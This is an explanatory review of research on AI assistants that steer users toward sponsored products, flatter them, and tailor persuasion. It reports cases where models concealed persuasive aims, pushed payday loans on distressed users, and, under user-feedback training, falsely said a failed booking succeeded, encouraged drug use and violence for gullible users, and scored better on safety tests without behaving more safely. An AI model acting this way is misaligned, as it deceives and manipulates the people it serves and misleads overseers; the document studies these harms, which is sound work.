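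Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points over a chatbot that only put those books first.

In the transcripts, the models praised the sponsored books in superlatives, described them in about 67 more words than the others, and tied them to what the reader had said they liked. They gave the alternatives caveats or a flat sentence or two. They rarely invented information outright. Choosing a sponsored book was most strongly associated with caveats about the other books, then with perfunctory descriptions of them, and then with personalisation. These are only associations, because the models chose their own techniques, but they suggest that someone looking for bias should pay attention to what the assistant plays down as well as to what it praises.

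Labels and a warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The published figures imply a confidence interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so a modest benefit is quite possible. Salvi and colleagues ran the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled version in February, with different participants, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment. The labels did not change what the chatbot wrote about the books, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

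### What the detection figures mean

The researchers' measure of detection combines two steps. They asked participants whether the system had been biased or had steered them, and asked those who said yes which books it had favoured. Anyone who said no scored zero. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3 per cent reported bias, and on average 80.1 per cent of the books they named were in fact sponsored:

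0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179, or 17.9 per cent.

The low score therefore comes mainly from people who noticed nothing. Those who noticed bias usually knew which book the chatbot was promoting. On the search page, only 24.4 per cent of the books people named were sponsored, barely better than guessing. Dividing the search group's score of 2.9 per cent by that figure suggests that about 12 per cent of the group reported bias, perhaps many of them out of a general suspicion of shopping sites. Some of the 22.3 per cent may also have reported bias out of general suspicion, although their accuracy suggests that most had seen something specific.

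Detection was low even with labels, at 35.1 per cent. The word "bias" may be part of the reason, because a person who has read a warning and seen a label may not think of the promotion as biased when the company has admitted to it. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

Concealment cut detection from 17.9 to 9.5 per cent, but it also cut sponsored choices from 61.2 to 40.7 per cent, because the chatbot hid its aim largely by persuading less. It personalised its praise less often and described the other books more fairly. Concealment roughly halved both detection and the chatbot's influence, measured as the rise in sponsored choices above the 20 per cent expected by chance.

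Figures from Salvi and colleagues suggest that the unconcealed version steered more people without their noticing than the concealed version did. The researchers nevertheless regard the concealed version as the most worrying, because it still shifted choices while being almost invisible. The unconcealed version moved at least 41 in every 100 people to a sponsored book, and only 22 reported any bias, so at least 19 were steered without reporting it. With the concealed version, 21 were steered and 15 reported bias, so the equivalent figure is at least 6. These are minimums, but the true numbers probably fall in the same order. Concealment would appeal most to a company that feared being caught, because a few customers who notice can tell everyone else.

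### Whether people stood by their choice

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues think this suggests the chatbot had really convinced people, because those pushed into a book they didn't want should have been more likely to take the dollar.

The steering may have mattered less than it seems. The chatbot searched the catalogue for books that fitted the request and picked the sponsored one at random from the matches, so a steered reader probably got a book about as suitable as any other. Most people in every group also preferred a dollar to a book worth several times as much. They evidently did not care greatly which book they got, and choices that matter little are easier to redirect. People might resist more, or at least seek a second opinion, when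 buying a mattress that costs a month's rent. Participants in the experiment could not get a second opinion because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online.

The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, named the sponsored books and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, but hardly changed in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. Learning that they had been steered made some people value the same book less. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the outcome harm was probably slight, and these people objected to the process.

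### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October, the programme covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

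OpenAI's stated policy is nearly the opposite of how Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot works. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that each ad will carry a label and appear apart from the answer. Advertisers do not see conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply, while another turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries to look for matching ads. A language model also reads the chat and suggests ads.

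If the separation works as described, ChatGPT's ads are more like the sponsored results on the search page, which hardly changed what people chose, than like the chatbot that argued for the sponsored options. Outsiders have little means of confirming that it does. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* points out that the company's privacy assurances are stated principles that have not been audited, and the same caution applies to its assurance that ads do not affect answers. Adblock Plus' *Ads in AI Report 2026* (2026) complains that users cannot see how ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot select their ads, though its publisher has an interest in the matter because it makes an ad blocker.

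Even when separate systems produce the answers and the ads, the conversation still determines which ad appears. If an answer tells the poor sleeper to consider a new mattress, a mattress advertisement becomes relevant. A developer that tuned its model to increase revenue could therefore unintentionally make it favour answers that lead to products. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but a rule that advertisers cannot influence individual answers would not prevent it.

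The rules are also changing quickly. At the US launch, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a late-August version that used only the current conversation. OpenAI said at the time that whether it uses anything more depends on the country and the user's settings. In February it kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. By August it was accepting some ads for health and financial products and had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). A user who read the terms in February could easily be wrong about them by autumn.

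Paying for a higher plan removes the ads, so whether users see them depends partly on money. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts to see who got which ads. They found that accounts representing people on lower incomes were more likely to get ads.

Other companies have made different choices. In January 2026, Google had ads in the AI summaries on its search pages but none in its Gemini chatbot, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). AiNews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* notes that Anthropic has said its assistant, Claude, will stay free of ads. None of these policies binds a mattress retailer that builds an assistant on one of these companies' models and writes the system prompt.

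### Asking for a comparison table

Users have some defence against a slanted recommendation, at least in tests without human participants. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated experiments from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (A. J. Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the system prompt, they told the model that it worked for a travel site with sponsoring airlines. A simulated user then asked for a flight to Mumbai. The options were a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and another on a similar schedule at $500 to $700.

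Ten freely downloadable models recommended the expensive flight in an average of 46.9 per cent of trials, and two OpenAI models did so in 53 per cent. The user's apparent wealth affected this rate far more than the site's commission did. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 10–15 per cent for a user with $500 and around 90 per cent for one with $200,000, while raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent made almost no difference. A user's profile can therefore affect whether they get the worse deal, although a rich traveller can afford the more expensive flight.

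The researchers then added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to compare every flight in a neutral table and then give the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1 per cent for the downloadable models and to zero for OpenAI's. Rewriting the system prompt to put the customer first had only reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45 to 26 per cent.

It is unclear how much the table contributed to this success, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight. That instruction alone brought the rate down to 2.4 per cent for the downloadable models and 6.5 per cent for OpenAI's, and nobody tested a table without it. Price is enough to decide between two flights that are otherwise alike, but the cheapest mattress may be a bad one. For a purchase like that, the user would have to say which qualities matter before seeing any recommendation.

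A table should still help against the techniques in the book experiment, because it gives each product the same space and leaves less room for caveats about rivals. The flight experiment supplied both options in advance, but an assistant that searches for mattresses and fills in the table itself could leave out the best rival or add a column for a feature that only the sponsor's product has. The OpenAI models in the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are also old, and newer ones may respond differently.

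The method also protects only users who suspect a slant or habitually ask for tables. In another experiment, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and the simulated user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 out of 1,000. Maier and colleagues did not test the table in this experiment, and they doubt that someone in financial distress would stop to compare offers.

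## Feedback between users and assistants

The assistants that promoted payday lenders were following instructions in their system prompts. An assistant can also favour what its user already believes, without any company asking for it. This sycophancy is harder to study than bias towards a sponsor because users react to it, and their reactions affect what the assistant writes next.

Researchers have described three feedback loops between users and assistants. In the first, an assistant's agreement during a conversation makes users more confident, and they then write messages that invite more agreement. In the second, a model picks up a small bias from human judgements in its training data, exaggerates it and passes it on to new users. In the third, a model trained on users' ratings learns to produce whatever they approve of.

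### Agreement within a conversation

A poor sleeper tells an assistant that they think their mattress is to blame. The assistant calls this a likely cause and explains how a sagging mattress can hurt the back. Slightly surer now, the sleeper takes the cause for granted and asks what kind of mattress to buy, so the assistant compares foam with springs. The sleeper then mentions a stiff back, which had seemed too trivial to bring up before, and the assistant treats it as further evidence. Each reply suits the message before it, but after several rounds neither of them has raised other possible causes, such as coffee.

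Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models side with their users. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. Random answers would have produced about the same rate, so this figure alone can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39 per cent of the time, and the paper reports that the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. That comparison covers only replies that explicitly took a side, which made up less than a third of a typical model's replies.

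The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an assistant for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person an assistant that treated their conduct as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people with the approving assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right than those with the critical one, and were half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had received criticism.

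Participants trusted the approving assistant more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people described the approving and critical assistants as objective or fair about equally often. Stanford University (2026) quotes Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, as saying that users know models flatter them, but people who know this in general can still miss flattery in a particular reply. Suspicion may not help much either, since telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found a similar result for warnings about sycophancy.

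The main weakness of the experiments is that they compare a supportive assistant with a critical one. Some of the difference may have arisen because criticism made people doubt themselves, rather than because agreement made them surer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral version. In one of their tests, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. The sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This study and that of Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so they don't contradict each other, but the result suggests that criticism accounts for part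 of the earlier difference.

### How a careful reasoner can be misled

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that an agreeable assistant could mislead even someone who weighs every piece of evidence correctly.

Suppose the sleeper is choosing between two explanations, the mattress and late coffee, and gives the mattress a 60 per cent chance. If the mattress is the cause, 80 per cent of the facts that come up will point to it (a stiff back, for example) and 20 per cent will point to coffee (a racing heart). If coffee is the cause, the percentages are reversed. A mattress fact is therefore four times as likely if the mattress is the cause as it is if coffee is. Each mattress fact multiplies the odds on the mattress by four, and each coffee fact divides them by four.

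The sleeper starts with odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and tells the assistant that they suspect the mattress. A sycophantic assistant supplies the kind of facts one would expect if that guess were right. Out of five facts, typically four will be about the mattress and one about coffee:

1.5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 96, or a probability of 99 per cent.

If coffee is the real cause and an unbiased assistant draws its facts from the sleeper's actual bad nights, typically four facts will point to coffee and one to the mattress. The odds on the mattress then fall to 1.5 ÷ 64, a probability of about 2 per cent, and the sleeper correctly concludes that coffee is to blame. The sycophantic assistant would have raised that probability to 99 per cent whatever the cause, because it chose its facts to fit the sleeper's guess.

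The same arithmetic shows why a group of such users learns nothing. Imagine 100 sleepers who all start at 60 per cent, of whom 60 tell the assistant they suspect the mattress and 40 say coffee. Each receives one fact chosen to fit their guess. On average, 48 of the first group and 8 of the second get a mattress fact, which raises their estimate to 85.7 per cent. The other 44 get a coffee fact and drop to 27.3 per cent. The average belief is

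0.56 × 85.7 + 0.44 × 27.3 = 60 per cent,

exactly where it began. If the assistant keeps supplying facts to fit the original guesses, about 60 people end up nearly certain of the mattress and 40 nearly certain of coffee, while the average stays at 60.

The sleepers' only mistake is to treat the assistant's facts as a fair sample. The assistant chose those facts based only on each person's own guess, so someone who knew this would stay at 60 per cent.

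Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a number puzzle. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another sequence from a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. All the sequences in the main comparisons obeyed the true rule, but the researchers varied how the chatbot chose them.

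| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences helped most, although 70 per cent of the people who saw them still failed to find the rule. Their loss of confidence was useful in itself, because most of them had good reason to doubt their guess.

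The puzzle had low stakes, and participants could learn about the rule only from the chatbot. In ordinary life, other evidence can break the loop. Someone who blames their mattress for waking at three will learn they were probably wrong if they buy a new one and still wake at three, even if the assistant agreed with them. Many questions people bring to assistants can't be tested this way, however, and someone who wonders whether a friend meant to insult them may never find out.

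### Three weeks of agreement

Conversations with other people can also correct a user's view, provided the user still has them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with an assistant. Compared with people who used the neutral version, those who used the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (*d* = 0.26), and expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand would take more effort (*d* = 0.18).

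To find out whether such effects last, the researchers recruited 1,364 Americans for a three-week experiment. Some used no AI. The rest had 12 conversations with an assistant that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, about doubtful decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. For the neutral version, a model removed approving phrases from each reply before participants saw it.

People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among participants who used the sycophantic assistant than among those who used the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). Users of the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70, *d* = 0.20). They felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest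 that the assistant made other people seem less understanding by comparison.

Several expected harms did not appear. People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as people in the neutral group did, felt as well understood by them, and scored the same for intellectual humility. They were also no more certain of their views, and their certainty did not grow over the three weeks. This is only weak evidence against a feedback loop that makes people steadily more confident, because the assistant forgot each conversation when it ended and participants could change topic every time, so there was little opportunity for it to reinforce a single belief. An assistant with a memory could return to the same belief for months, and may also lead users to disclose more for it to agree with.

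People may choose a sycophantic assistant over the alternatives. In another experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### How a small bias grows between people and models

An assistant can influence people without agreeing with them, by passing on a bias it learned from other people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to a model and back to people.

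Researchers showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but participants called 53 per cent of all the arrays sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new arrays as sad.

The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If 53 of every 100 posts on a sleep forum blame the mattress and 47 blame coffee, and nothing else in the posts predicts which, a program that has to guess the cause will be right most often if it always answers "mattress". A 53 per cent majority then becomes 100 per cent of its answers. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random labels with a 3-point bias towards sadness, and it called every array sad. When they put the same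 bias into otherwise accurate labels, the program's bias stayed at 3 points.

In the last stage, 50 new people judged each array, saw the program's answer and could change their own. Before using the program, they called 49.9 per cent of arrays sad. With it, the average rose to 56.3 per cent, and reached 61.4 per cent in the final block of trials. These figures count the judgements people made before seeing the program's answer for that array, so people had learned the bias rather than simply copying answers. When people saw answers from other humans instead, their bias did not grow.

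People learned more bias from the program than from other people, partly because the program's answers were more biased. But they also learned less of the bias when the researchers described the same program as another human. They apparently expected the AI to be good at the task, and it is reasonable to learn from someone better than you.

A second task tested whether people noticed how much algorithms influenced them. They estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, working in turn with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and an erratic one. The accurate algorithm improved their own estimates by about as much as the biased one distorted them. Yet people reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, which suggests that they underestimated the biased one's effect.

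Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38 per cent of trials, up from 32 per cent.

Nobody in these main experiments trained a new model on the judgements of people whom the first model had biased, so the full loop, in which a bias grows with each round, is a prediction. It is plausible for assistants, because developers train new models partly on text that people wrote with the help of older ones. But the experiments used much simpler systems, and developers can filter their training data. A loop that starts with accurate answers could also make people more accurate.

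### Training on approval

Developers can train a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. This is inexpensive and often improves the answers, but users rate only what they see at the time. A thumbs-up for the mattress suggestion has the same effect on training whether the suggestion was correct or merely agreeable.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far training on user feedback could push a model towards manipulating users. They had a small Meta model, which already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the ratings and repeated the cycle.

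Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users gave low ratings to replies that admitted the error, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when the user wanted approval for them.

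The researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users reward good advice and only a minority reward harmful encouragement. The minority's background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A developer who read a random sample of 100 conversations would expect to find about two with such users. A real assistant could get similar cues from a profile or memory.

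Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the data worked better, but sometimes led the model to manipulate people more subtly.

The results call for caution mainly because the users were simulated. The researchers designed some of them to reward harmful behaviour, and these users probably gave clearer signs of being gullible than real people do. The experiment therefore shows that training on user ratings can produce harmful behaviour if some users reward it, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority plausibly would, since people like having their views confirmed and can't see everything an assistant does.

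In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because it flattered and agreed with users excessively. OpenAI later said that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before release had liked it, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, though the company said it would add one. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, but it shows that releasing a model can be a mistake even when its first users like it.

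Sycophancy is common across AI assistants, not only OpenAI's, and probably comes in part from people's preference for agreeable answers, according to 2024 Anthropic research cited by Fortune (2026).

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such effects in ordinary use. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had a language model classify the conversations.

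One of their measures was *reality distortion potential*, a conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs, which they rated on four levels from none to severe. They rated it mild if the assistant flattered the user or left a small error uncorrected, moderate if it endorsed questionable beliefs, and severe if it invented information or confirmed a delusion, such as a supposed government plot against the user.

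Severe cases made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048 per cent, about 1 in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily at the same rate.

Neither percentage is precise. The classifier came within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. With events this rare, even a few false alarms per thousand conversations could outnumber the real cases. The study probably also missed some people who had adopted a false belief, because they may never have mentioned it to the assistant.

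The distortion came more often from the assistant endorsing what the user already believed, especially about other people's thoughts and motives, than from invented facts, which were seldom the source. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. In most of the patterns the researchers identified, the distortion grew during the conversation. This fits the feedback loop within a conversation but doesn't prove that the assistant drove the growth, since someone with an elaborate theory might keep adding to it whatever the assistant replied.

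Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They tracked reality distortion and whether users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems rose over the year, particularly from about June, but stayed below 10 per cent. The share also rose within personal subjects, so a shift towards discussing those subjects cannot fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers could not identify the cause. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed over the year.

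Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that clashed with their values. Many users in this last group said they regretted a message the assistant had drafted for them. Users who hold a false belief, unlike those who regret a decision, usually don't know that anything went wrong, so their ratings give developers little warning of the harm.

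Instead of training on raw ratings, many developers use a *preference model*, a separate model that learns to predict which of several replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to confirm a doubtful claim or make a personal decision for the user, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Its choices included about as many problematic replies as a random pick would have, so it had not learned the bias in users' ratings, but it did not correct the problem either.

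According to the paper, developers also train models on examples based on written principles, although human feedback remains central. Some developers now look for sycophancy in real conversations as well as in tests. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found it most often in relationship advice, so a test with only factual questions would miss much of it.

### When agreement is right

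Users are often right, and a good assistant should agree with them when they are. If a user who sleeps badly correctly suspects their evening coffee, an assistant that blamed the mattress to seem balanced would not help them. The critical assistant in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues condemned people's conduct whatever they had done, which is no more honest than always approving of it. A reply is sycophantic when the assistant would have agreed even if the user had been wrong. Researchers can seldom tell this from a single conversation, so they have to compare replies to different users or to opposite claims.

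Approval can also be valuable in itself. In one of the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal problem with an assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant felt they received more emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and more recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.73) than those with the neutral one. The two groups rated the practical information they received about the same. An assistant could probably provide much of this comfort by acknowledging that a situation is painful, without saying that the user handled it well.

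Ratings can reward accuracy as well as flattery. People notice when a recipe fails or code does not run, and can give a thumbs-down soon afterwards, so training on these ratings should make a model more accurate. Ratings are a much poorer guide when the result takes months to appear or never does, as with advice to leave a partner. Even then, users differ in what they want, and 45 per cent of the people who tried three assistants preferred either the neutral or the challenging one.

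There is little evidence that newer models flatter users less. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated how much various models, including GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2, agreed with and flattered users, and found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy. This eases the fear that competition for users was making models steadily more sycophantic, but it does not show that they have improved. The ordinary GPT-5.1 in the number puzzle still tended to confirm people's guesses.

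The same study found that chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic agreed with and flattered users more than any ordinary model it examined. Experiments that rely on such instructions could therefore exaggerate the effect of everyday assistants. Cheng and colleagues checked for this and found that their approving assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Their comparison used models from 2025 or earlier, so it would need repeating on current assistants.

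## Whether tailoring to the individual makes an assistant more persuasive

A sycophantic assistant adapts to its users by agreeing with them. An assistant with something to sell could instead use what it knows about a user to pick the argument most likely to persuade them, which advertisers and political campaigners call *microtargeting*. But the mattress retailer's assistant might persuade a poor sleeper without knowing anything about them. To find out what personal information adds, an experiment has to compare two assistants with the same aim, only one of which has the information, but some of the best-known studies made a different comparison.

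### Kinds of tailoring

*Demographic* tailoring uses facts such as age, education or employment. If the poor sleeper is 70, the retailer's assistant can talk about stiff joints. Tailoring by *personality* uses traits such as extraversion or anxiety, so a nervous buyer might hear about the money-back guarantee first. Tailoring by *stated opinion* starts from what users already think, so the assistant can respond to someone who says their last mattress made no difference. With *memory*, the assistant can bring up the sore back the user mentioned three weeks ago. A developer could also *train* a model on one user's reactions, so that it gradually learns which wording persuades them.

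*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* gives the usual explanation of why tailoring should make a message more persuasive. It argues that people find a message more relevant, and relate it to themselves more readily, when it matches their personality, motives or identity.

### Advertisements matched to personality

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, used OpenAI's models to write advertisements and political appeals for particular kinds of people, and tested them on 1,788 participants in seven experiments. One short prompt asked for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another asked for one for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted participants were, the more they tended to prefer the first ad. The researchers tested 33 such effects, matching messages about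 products, exercise and climate policy to people's personality or moral values. Thirty went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching by openness and extraversion worked most consistently, and matching by agreeableness did not work.

Most of these comparisons set a matching message against one written for a different kind of person, so an introvert may prefer the quiet ad because it appeals to them or because the lively one puts them off. Only the last experiment, with 297 people, included ordinary ads. ChatGPT used each participant's most pronounced trait to write them an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers. People who saw the personalised Rome ad first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw an ordinary one first. When the researchers compared each person's answers to the personalised and ordinary Rome ads, the gap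 was $58. Personalised ads for the trainers brought no significant gain.

Participants named a price but bought nothing, and matching messages to people affected those prices less than it affected ratings. In an experiment where each person saw only one message per topic, those who got a matching message rated it as more persuasive but were not significantly more willing to pay or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relies on ratings, and people can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their minds. In two rounds, 440 and then 804 people judged ten real political ads from Facebook, and found an ad more persuasive when it suited their level of openness to experience.

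### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested demographic tailoring. In the study, 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned which side participants argued and whether their opponent received six facts about them: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

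When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people without such facts. That figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of tailoring. GPT-4 without the facts also raised the odds, by 22 per cent, though this increase was not significant. Dividing one result by the other isolates the tailoring:

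1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or odds about 49 per cent higher.

The original paper reported this difference as significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and the difference was not significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 3 per cent reduction in the odds to a 128 per cent increase. The debates therefore do not establish that tailoring helped, although a large benefit remains possible. Human debaters showed no detectable gain from the same six facts, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use them.

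### Nearly 77,000 conversations about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), by far the largest test, found that tailoring had a small effect. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

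The researchers tried three ways of tailoring. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations, along with the participants' opinions and nine demographic and political facts about them. In the third, a separate *reward model* used the same kinds of information to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would most persuade the participant, and the assistant sent that reply.

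Across all methods, tailoring increased persuasion by 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No single method added more than one point in any experiment, and other changes increased persuasion more.

| Change | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the participant, all methods combined | 0.4 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
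| Choosing replies with a reward model, in freely downloadable models | 2.3 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a written message from it | 2.9 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

In the final experiment, conversations with the leading models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points in total. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably came from *post-training*, the training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text. The reward model increased one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's.

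More persuasive conversations generally contained more checkable claims, but those claims were often less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were rated accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for so many facts may run out of reliable ones.

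Both kinds of training used data from thousands of people. Hackenburg and colleagues did not train a model on one person's reactions over time, so their result provides little evidence about that kind of tailoring.

### One point compared with ten

Suppose 1,000 poor sleepers talk to the retailer's assistant, and each point of persuasion produces one extra buyer per 100 people. Without personal information, the assistant moves people by 10 points and wins 100 extra buyers. Tailoring adds one point, which makes 110. The retailer could get the same result by having 100 more people talk to the untailored assistant:

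1,100 × 0.10 = 110.

With a million customers, the one percentage point that tailoring adds would sell another 10,000 mattresses, so a company might well think it worth doing. But if a regulator banned tailoring, the assistant would keep 10 of its 11 points of influence, or about 91 per cent.

A one-point gain is also hard to detect. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple experiment needs about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. It needs about 9,800 per group to have the same chance of detecting a one-point effect, because an effect one-tenth the size requires 100 times as many people. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 people debating each version of GPT-4. A study of that size will usually miss a small benefit, and if it finds a statistically significant one, it will probably overestimate it.

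### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less than they first appear to. The corrected interval for the debates includes gains close to zero, so the effect there could be as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. PUPPET also found no significant benefit from a profile.

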